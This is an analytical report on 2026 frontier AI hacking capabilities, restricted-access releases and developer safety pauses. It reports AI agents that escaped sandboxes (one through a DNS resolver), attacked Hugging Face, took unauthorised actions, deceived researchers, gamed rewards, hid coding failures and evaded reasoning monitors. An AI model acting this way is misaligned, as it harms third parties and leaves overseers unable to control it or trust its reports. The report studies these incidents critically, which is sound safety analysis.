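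The release came surprisingly soon after Anthropic had described the problem as unsolved. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" the robust safeguards a general release would need. A week later, it called its new safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* also remarked on how quickly the company had changed its position.

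Anthropic may simply have been finishing its tests and unwilling to announce a result before it had one. It may also have felt pressure from OpenAI, which already had a strong hacking model on sale. Anthropic's own account fits both explanations. It wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, and accepted filters that blocked many harmless requests in order to do so. A developer that can't yet separate dangerous questions from innocent ones can release sooner by blocking both. This annoys customers but doesn't lower the standard of safety, provided the filters are hard to evade, and AISI's partial success leaves some doubt about that. (The US government's order then kept both models off the market from 12 June to 1 July.)

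### How soon rivals caught up

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to release a model with similar hacking skills in six to 18 months. OpenAI seemed to do so in less than a month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. AISI later raised GPT-5.5's score to three.

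That comparison was misleading because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and the partners had a better one. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, which no earlier model had completed.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend (range 3 to 13) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range 1 to 5). These ranges are wide, but the best estimate is that OpenAI's model was a few months behind Anthropic's at the end of April.

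OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.5. The public version had strict safeguards, and only vetted defenders could use a version with fewer. Attackers could gain from the public release only by getting around its safeguards, so the defenders' head start depended more on when an equally capable model became available without safeguards. That usually happens when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

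AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that in July 2026 the best downloadable models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI described the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, narrowed it a little when its weights came out on 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that the model completed a 32-step attack once in ten attempts. It was much worse at building exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break into a system. It never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

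*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued on 26 June that it was already too late to keep these abilities from attackers. AISI's results suggest this claim came some months too early. But in November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026). It refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

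| Available from | Model | Who could use it | Completed the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | 6 of 10 attempts (early version: 3) |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Everyone, with safeguards; vetted defenders with fewer | 3 of 10 |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (weights) | Anyone, with no effective safeguards | 1 of 10 |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights) | Anyone, with no effective safeguards | Matched Mythos 5 on three newer tests |

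Anthropic's forecast was therefore too long for its closest commercial rival, which came near Mythos Preview within a month, but about right for a model that attackers could use freely, which took seven to eight months.

### How long a head start should last

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) examines how long defenders should have a new AI model before its developer releases it to everyone. The paper models a race between attackers and defenders over each software flaw. Defenders have to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install everywhere. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it to the flaw. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it has.

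Those probabilities show why it matters who gets the new model first. With Opus 4.6, an attacker has a 22 percent chance each week of finding a flaw and a 14 percent chance of turning it into an exploit. Mythos Preview raises these to 31 and 26 percent. A step with a 14 percent chance takes about seven weeks on average (1 / 0.14), so adding up the steps gives the average time each side needs for a single flaw:

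| Who has Mythos Preview | Attackers have an exploit after | Defenders ship a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Releasing the model to everyone speeds up both sides, but it doubles the attackers' lead from a week and a half to three weeks, because the new model improves their steps more. If only defenders have the model, they finish a week and a half before the attackers. Withholding it from everyone leaves the attackers ahead. (These times leave out the attackers' second route through the patch, which Mythos-level models have made much faster. Axios reported that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.)

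The developer chooses a window of W weeks in which defenders have the model and attackers do not. Its payoff is

payoff = defenders' welfare − c × W

where c is what each week of delay costs it. A longer window improves defenders' welfare, but each additional week helps less than the one before, while the cost of delay rises steadily. The best window ends when another week would help defenders by less than c.

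Landolt and colleagues calculated that the best window of restricted access before public release is 24 weeks for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, when attackers and defenders compete over two flaws. Compared with an immediate public release, this lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, or by about a fifth, so most attacks still happen.

The 24-week figure depends heavily on choices the researchers had to make. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. The researchers also had no public data on what delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of values and chose one for which the best window was neither zero nor endless. At that value, a week's delay costs the developer a twentieth of the damage attackers do in a week with one unpatched flaw. Landolt and colleagues say the result supports early access for defenders but does not establish a precise duration.

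The weekly probabilities are also estimates, made from published test scores by a panel of five "experts". All five were the same language model, GPT-5.1, playing different roles, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. When the researchers varied the estimates within the panel's range of disagreement, early access for defenders was still the best policy in 95 percent of cases. But one model is likely to make the same mistakes in all five roles, so the panel's disagreement probably understates the uncertainty.

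For a developer with competitors, the model's most important omission is rival developers. In the model, attackers stay at the level of Opus 4.6 until the developer itself gives them something better, so the head start lasts as long as the developer wants. Landolt and colleagues leave competition to future work.

### When attackers have another source

Commey adds the missing competition. Attackers may get a substitute for the restricted model from a rival's release, by stealing the weights, or through distillation. A head start succeeds only if defenders finish protecting their systems before the attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model. If τ is the length of the window, the chance of this is

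μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. A rate is one divided by the average time, so defenders who need nine weeks on average have a μ of 1/9 per week. The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would beat the attackers if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before it does.

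Nine weeks is a reasonable figure for both the window and the defenders. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, and Landolt and colleagues cite an average of about 63 days for companies in the software sector to fix known flaws. If attackers also need nine weeks on average to find a substitute, defenders finish first 43 percent of the time. If attackers need 36 weeks, the chance is 57 percent. The same formula gives the results for other windows:

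| Attackers' average time to find a substitute | 9-week window | 24-week window | Window that never closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| 36 weeks | 57% | 77% | 80% |
| They never find one | 63% | 93% | 100% |

Landolt and colleagues' 24-week window looks very good in the bottom row, which uses their assumption. In the top row, extending the window from nine to 24 weeks gains defenders only seven percentage points, because by then most attackers already have what the developer is withholding. A developer with fast rivals therefore gets less protection for each week of lost sales.

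Helping defenders work faster can do more than lengthening the window. If defenders needed four and a half weeks instead of nine, a nine-week window would succeed 63 percent of the time against attackers who find a substitute in nine weeks, and 80 percent of the time against those who take 36. If defenders still needed nine weeks, doubling the window to 18 would raise the chances only to 49 and 73 percent. Because many open-source flaws were already waiting to be patched, money for maintainers was probably a better use of Anthropic's resources than a longer delay. Anthropic donated only $4 million, compared with $100 million in credits, which mostly helped organisations find more flaws.

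The middle row is closest to what happened in 2026, at least for attackers who rely on free downloads. They waited 30 to 34 weeks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Criminals or governments able to steal a model or defeat its safeguards may have waited much less, but nobody outside those groups knows how long they waited.

The window closed on 9 June only if Fable 5's filters failed at once. In that case, attackers had the model after nine weeks, and the defenders' chance was 57 percent. If the filters held, attackers still had to find a substitute, and the defenders' chance was 80 percent, as shown in the last column. Good filters raised that chance by up to 23 percentage points, more than withholding the model for another 15 weeks would have.

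Defenders who joined late had much less time. On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. They had at most a week before Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic first had to check their security. If the filters had failed on the first day, these defenders would have had about a 10 percent chance of having finished their repairs, according to the formula. That estimate is too high, because the formula assumes that defenders are as likely to finish in their first week as in any later one, whereas real repairs take some minimum time.

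Commey's larger point is that a restriction also delays defenders whom the developer leaves out. Suppose that, on average, well-funded attackers need 12 weeks to find a substitute for the model and small hospitals need a year. After six months of restriction, 89 percent of those attackers would have a substitute, but only 39 percent of the hospitals would. Releasing the model then would give most of the hospitals an ability they lacked, while few of those attackers would gain anything new. But it would also give the model's full ability to amateur criminals who could never have found a substitute, and the damage they do might outweigh the benefit.

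An attack in July 2026 showed how safeguards can obstruct defenders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model that they could run on the company's own machines. Hugging Face still recommended that developers keep safeguards on hosted models, but it advised defenders to arrange a downloadable alternative for emergencies. A restriction harms defenders less if they can quickly apply for an exemption.

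Commey also compared four policies in a simulation with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 44 percent of combinations, early access for defenders in 31 percent, permanent restriction in 18 percent, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 7 percent. These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Permanent restriction did best in 32 percent of combinations with wider ranges and in only 8 percent with narrower ones. The simulation is more useful for identifying when each policy works. Permanent restriction did best when many amateurs would misuse the model and skilled attackers were slow to find a substitute. Early access did best when misuse was likely but many defenders would also benefit from the eventual release.

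By that standard, early access was defensible for Mythos Preview. Open weights would have given amateurs an ability they could not otherwise have had until the autumn, while a permanent restriction would have kept it from most defenders even after attackers had it. The restriction probably reduced harm to users of Firefox and other software that partners repaired quickly. Nobody has measured how many attacks it prevented. The figures on patches suggest that its benefit to open-source software was much smaller by the time Fable 5 came out.

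### Publicity and favoured customers

Some critics thought the danger was exaggerated. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) described a debate over whether Mythos Preview signalled a surge in AI-assisted hacking or whether Anthropic was "just building hype" for an ordinary improvement. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises its abilities. Sceptics also noted that GPT-5.5 had scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests and that releasing GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe.

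Epoch AI's review of the public evidence supports one of Anthropic's two main claims, that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at building exploits. It is less certain that the model was much better at finding flaws, although the flaws that partners found attracted most of the attention. Serious flaws reported by 21 major organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But those organisations had begun to search much harder, helped by Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort. The same doubt applies to the flaws found in Firefox, because Mozilla did not report putting as much effort into searching with Opus 4.6.

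The data-transfer program curl was a stricter test because its maintainers had already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems better than the earlier tools had. One program can't settle whether the model is better, but this comparison is fairer than counting flaws in software that nobody had searched as thoroughly. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this work were raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

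Skill at building exploits is enough to justify caution, because an attacker who knows of a flaw still needs a way to exploit it. AISI, which had no product to sell, also found a large improvement. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, because OpenAI had put safeguards on the public version. OpenAI's release does raise the question of whether Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview with safeguards in April. Anthropic said in its 22 May post that neither it nor any other company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model.

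The restriction would also have been an expensive way to get publicity. Judging by how quickly models lose revenue share on OpenRouter, a model released nine weeks late without improvement would start with a share about 47 percent smaller than if it had been released on time. Anthropic lost less than that because Fable 5 was an improved model, and the partners' later purchases and the attention made up for some of the loss. Anthropic may have had another commercial reason to wait, since a company short of computers gives up fewer sales by limiting access. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic warned that it might not have enough computers to meet demand, and it planned to remove the model from its subscriptions after two weeks unless it had spare capacity. Publicity and a shortage of computers may both have made the decision easier, but neither explains the test results.

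The accusation that Anthropic favoured large customers is better supported. Most of the named partners were among the world's largest technology companies, and several, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold the other participants access to the model through their cloud services. Once the credits ran out, Anthropic would charge participants more than twice what it later charged for Fable 5. Commey points out that a developer can profit from controlled access even if the restriction gives defenders no useful time, so it may restrict a model for longer than is good for the public.

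Starting with large organisations made sense because one repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who uses it. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. It had also included the Linux Foundation from the beginning and invited open-source maintainers to apply. The number of people protected justifies early access for companies whose software many others depend on, but it is a weaker reason to leave out small security firms, which protect clients such as schools and clinics that have no specialists of their own.

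On 6 October, Anthropic expanded a programme that lets security teams apply to use its most capable models with fewer filters. A small firm that joined that day had at most eight weeks before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

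## What happened when developers stopped for safety reasons in late 2026?

Limiting who may use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, does not prevent harm the model does while its developer is still training and testing it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into other organisations' systems from inside OpenAI's research environment, and Anthropic also had incidents. Both companies stopped part of their training. In the autumn, OpenAI stopped again and dropped a model it had planned to launch within weeks, and Anthropic postponed work on its next model. Their rivals kept releasing models in the meantime.

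### The attack on Hugging Face

Developers test unreleased models in sandboxes, digital environments that normally have no connection to the internet. In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes, and hundreds of them joined the cyberattack on Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

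Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in afterwards, thought the agents were trying to raise their scores rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. If cheating earns the same reward as honest work, the model may learn to cheat, and a model that is good at hacking has more ways to cheat.

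OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company first halted every research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each one to decide whether it could safely restart. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Other work was on hold for longer. On 18 August this still included OpenAI's largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra, which it released as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

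OpenAI wrote that the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. It gave a figure only for monitoring, which it estimated uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Automatic detectors now check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. Staff are expected to pause the run if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an urgent alert.

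Permanent monitoring may reduce OpenAI's work more than the two-week pause did. If the supply of computers is fixed, monitoring that adds 20 percent to the computing needed for a task reduces the amount of monitored work by a sixth. Over a year, that is equivalent to stopping the work for almost nine weeks. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI can buy more computers and the overhead varies from one kind of work to another.

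Anthropic disclosed around the end of August that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model had assumed it was in a simulation, and continued to do so even after finding evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters, and said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

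Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the two companies' pauses a good first step, but he told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI had another escape less than three weeks later.

### The second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent was working on an information-search task in a sandbox without internet access. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of computers, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI published a technical report on the escape on 25 September and said it was pausing the training of its most advanced models.

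The escape was serious, even though sending questions to a chatbot does far less damage than attacking a company, because the agent had found a gap in sandbox security that OpenAI had announced only a month before. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a pause that also covered evaluation and any use of OpenAI's top models with tools. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, went further and wrote that the company had stopped running its most capable models altogether until it had strengthened its systems.

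News reports gave different impressions of why OpenAI paused training. The Associated Press article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) connects the pause with OpenAI's disclosure a few hours earlier that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without instructions to do so. But those incidents dated from the summer, and OpenAI's technical report gives the escape of 20 September as the reason for the pause. An OpenAI agent may also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, according to evidence found by Transluce, an independent research group. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about it.

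OpenAI set no date for restarting. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then have people attack the repaired system to look for other gaps. It also told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. The US government did not press developers to pause. President Trump said that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China.

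OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, with a safety report, on 17 November, 53 days after announcing the pause. The pause covered evaluation as well as training, so OpenAI must have resumed some of this work, at least for this model, early enough to test Astra and write up the results.

### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, before GPT-6.2 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, summarises the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. In internal tests, however, it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and it went beyond its assigned tasks without permission.

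OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). On 28 September, three days after the training pause, the company confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra gave up less easily on its work than before, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the things the model did without permission.

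Jain's explanation makes the two faults easier to understand. An agent that meets an obstacle can stop and report it, or look for a workaround. Customers want an agent that keeps trying, because they are paying for finished work. But some workarounds involve files or apps that the user never gave the agent permission to use. If every workaround fails, an agent trained to finish tasks may report success anyway. OpenAI therefore couldn't remove the faults without losing some of what made the model better than its predecessor.

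The September escape exposed a weakness in the sandbox, which OpenAI could repair without changing the model. A stronger sandbox would not have solved the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, because the faults were in the model's own behaviour. Customers would also have run it with access to their own email, documents and code, where OpenAI controls much less.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. A coding agent that lies about its work is a poor product, and business customers would have found out. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington, when a show of caution may have been useful. Still, OpenAI gave up an upgrade that was weeks from launch and better at the work customers pay most for. Safety is a credible reason for the decision, even though it overlapped with product quality.

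The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while the Journal called it a cancellation. The New York Times also reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. "Cancellation" is right for the model itself, because GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra directly replaced GPT-6 Astra. Customers experienced a delay, because they got their upgrade 50 days after the announcement. The launch had been planned for sometime in October, so they waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned. OpenAI may have built GPT-6.2 Astra from the rejected version, in which case "delay" would also describe the engineering fairly well.

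### What rivals released in the meantime

OpenAI stayed in the market while it worked on a replacement. It had released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before the cancellation. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on updated versions of both, is dated 7 October. But OpenAI's most capable product was still the GPT-6 Astra released in early September.

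Google released its Gemini 4 models in October, and by the end of the month Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models, had put one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken it by mid-November. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra arrived, it scored 62 on the firm's index, between Fable 5.2 at 65 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. That put OpenAI back in second place within two months of cancelling a flagship model.

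OpenAI also lowered its price after the delay. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20 percent less than GPT-6 Astra. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's figures from a test of long professional tasks, in which the new model scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. On Artificial Analysis's tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4 on average, compared with $26.54 for Fable 5.2. The price cut doesn't show that the delay hurt OpenAI, because a company may cut its price either to win back customers after falling behind or because its new model needs fewer tokens and is cheaper to run.

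Some early users were unimpressed by the model despite its high rankings. 极客公园 reports that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable eight minutes after the launch. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found it unstable and odd, and saw no clear progress over its predecessor. A few first-day opinions are weak evidence, but if they are right, OpenAI gave up some improvement as well as about seven weeks by dropping GPT-6.1 Astra.

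A company can fall in quality rankings without losing many customers, but data from the OpenRouter marketplace allow a rough estimate of the sales at stake. A frontier version's share of revenue there falls by about 7 percent a week, starting four weeks after its launch. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra would have begun losing share on 1 October and lost about 37 percent of it by 17 November, when its replacement arrived. If GPT-6.1 Astra had replaced it in the middle of October, the loss would have been about 13 percent. The difference is a noticeable loss of sales for one autumn, but OpenRouter's buyers can change models in minutes, and most of OpenAI's customers are slower to leave. The 7 percent rate is also an average for many versions, and GPT-6 Astra may have held its customers better or worse than that.

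### Did GPT-6.2 Astra fix the faults?

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the new models, on the day they launched. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests, particularly those that simulate agents' work, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

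This suggests that OpenAI brought the model's tendency to act without permission back to roughly the level of GPT-6 Astra, which had never tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal in OpenAI's tests. But the summary refers only to "most" tests and does not mention this fault specifically, so it may be an exception.

The result on deception is worse. OpenAI's own tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures, according to a report by The New Stack cited in Owen's (2026) *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*. Failing to mention an obstacle is a milder fault than inventing a success, but it can mislead a user just as badly. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program and isn't told about a test it couldn't run will assume that the program works. Owen points out that the headline gives no basis for the comparison. A rise from 1 to 2 percent would be a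 nuisance, but a rise from 20 to 40 percent would make the agent's reports nearly useless.

Two other findings make the good results harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, since models now recognise the tests more easily. That is plausible, though nobody can say how much ground it has lost. The doubt mainly affects the good results, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and a fault that still appears is probably real.

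Whether OpenAI met its own bar depends on what the bar was. If a new model had to be no worse than the last in any respect, GPT-6.2 Astra failed on reporting obstacles, and OpenAI launched it after Google and Anthropic had moved ahead. If one kind of honesty could decline slightly in exchange for better results elsewhere, the launch was consistent with the cancellation. Jain's phrase fits either reading. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests, which would show how much the model improved in the seven weeks. OpenAI would lose little by publishing them, because it no longer has to sell GPT-6.1 Astra.

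The report also placed GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's "High" category for AI self-improvement, making it the first model the company had released in that category. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and security in response. Astra replaced a model withheld over its behaviour, but it was in one respect more dangerous than anything OpenAI had sold before, and its safety depended more on those controls.

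### Anthropic's later start

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Some headlines wrongly implied that Anthropic was withholding a finished model. Its existing models stayed on sale.

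Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic delayed training to deal with safety and security concerns. Amodei stressed that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the decision. Amodei (2026) explains his general reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that AI is now overtaking people in one field after another and developers should go slowly enough to steer it. He also proposes legislation and presents Anthropic's own steps as a first attempt to follow it voluntarily.

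The delay is about six weeks if pretraining does begin in January. The resulting loss is harder to estimate than the loss from a late release. Further training and testing follow pretraining, so customers won't notice anything for months. Meanwhile, Anthropic can use the same computers to serve customers, improve its current models or do safety research. It can also keep improving its methods and data, so a model started in January may be better than one started in November. The 27 to 34 percent loss of starting share estimated earlier for a model released six weeks late is therefore an upper limit. It would apply only if the release were delayed by the full six weeks and the model were no better for it.

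Anthropic was also in a good position to wait, since Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index. Amodei hopes that a careful company can push others to match its standards, which works best from the lead, but he concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's six-week delay eases that tension a little, though it would have been a stronger sign of the company's intentions if Anthropic had been in third place.

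### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

In the second part of the announcement, Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using the model internally for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds a better version of itself without human guidance and each new version does the same.

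A fixed wait slows development more when the development cycle is shorter. If each model is needed to build the next and this takes 90 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days, or by about 16 percent. If AI researchers one day cut the cycle to a week, the same wait would make it three weeks and slow progress to a third of its speed. The rule therefore slows Anthropic little now but would become a serious restraint in the situation it is meant for. The actual slowdown would be smaller than these figures, because staff can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

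The two weeks are also useful for testing. Anthropic's 24-hour test of Mythos Preview in February missed the model's worst behaviour. Suppose again that a model attempts a cover-up in one of every million transcripts, and testers can review 100,000 a day. Their chance of seeing a case is about 10 percent after one day and 75 percent after 14. The chance would be lower if the test tasks were less varied than real work, as they were in February, or if the model behaved better when a task looked like a test.

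How much the rule restrains Anthropic also depends on whether it covers early snapshots of a model and which models count as advancing the frontier. The wait begins when training ends, but staff can use snapshots before then. If they are allowed to use a nearly finished snapshot for capability research, the rule delays very little. A developer that improves its models in many small steps could also move far beyond the old frontier without any single step appearing to qualify.

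One objection to Anthropic's measures is that they are too small. Adler complained that companies were making ad hoc decisions to slow down in the summer pauses. The same complaint applies to Anthropic's one-time delay, which the company chose and can end on its own. It applies less to the 14-day wait, a standing rule that others can predict. Six weeks is also short compared with the problem. OpenAI had another escape after two months of work on security, and it needed seven weeks to replace GPT-6.1 Astra with a model that still had part of the same fault.

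The opposite objection is that slowing down sets developers back too far, since rivals don't wait. Lotz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged the competitive disadvantage. Trump's remark about brakes reflects the same worry about rival countries, and Amodei partly shares it, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to the British AI Security Institute's figures, the best downloadable models in July, many of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. If Anthropic's six-week delay set its progress back by the full six weeks, and other American developers delayed as long with the same effect, they would lose between a fifth and a third of that lead. They could delay once and keep most of the lead, but they would lose it if they did so every few months, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

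### How the cases compare

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Cost to the developer | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, from late July | Attack on Hugging Face | 2 weeks; the largest run for longer | Research time, then monitoring at about 20% of the computing power monitored | The attack, through its victim and outside reviewers |
| Anthropic's training of unreleased models, summer | Two incidents, one in a British government test | Several weeks | Research time; about 150 engineers moved to security | The incidents, through the test's organiser and outside reviewers |
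| OpenAI's most advanced training, from 25 September | An agent's escape to a public chatbot | At most 53 days for GPT-6.2 Astra | Training and testing time | Traces that the agents left on the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Deception and unauthorised actions in internal tests | Cancelled; successor after 50 days | An upgrade due in October, and some revenue share | The successor's behaviour, but not the cancelled model's |
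| Anthropic's next pretraining run, announced 30 November | No incident | About 6 weeks or more | A later next model, partly offset by other uses of the computers | The start date, if evaluators inside the company may report it |

Only the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra took a product away from customers. In the other cases, the developers slowed their research while still selling their existing models, so the pauses mainly affected future models. That probably made the decisions easier. Autumn sales figures would therefore be a poor guide to what the pauses cost, because most of the effect would appear in 2027.

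The reasons for stopping also changed between July and November. OpenAI first stopped after its agents attacked another company, then after an escape that did little harm, then because of a fault it found in its own tests. Anthropic went from pausing after incidents to postponing a training run before anything had gone wrong. Stopping earlier is better for safety, but it leaves outsiders with less to examine. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions by its attackers, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could use GPT-6.1 Astra, and a training run that has not started produces no evidence.

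People inside Anthropic are best placed to confirm its delay. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could check what the computing clusters are doing in December and when pretraining begins. They could also check the 14-day wait after each new model by comparing when training ended with when a researcher first used the model to improve another.

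## Can rivals agree to wait?

Evaluators may be able to confirm that Anthropic has postponed a training run, but Anthropic cannot make OpenAI or Google postpone theirs. Developers have allowed for this in their safety policies, which let them relax promised precautions if a rival is careless. In September 2026, leaders of four companies went further and spoke in favour of slowing down together. Each company would be tempted to abandon such a slowdown, and an agreement to bring it about may be illegal.

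### What each developer promises alone

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, made no exception for what rivals did. It barred the company from releasing a model that still posed more than a "medium" risk once safeguards were in place. OpenAI added an exception on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

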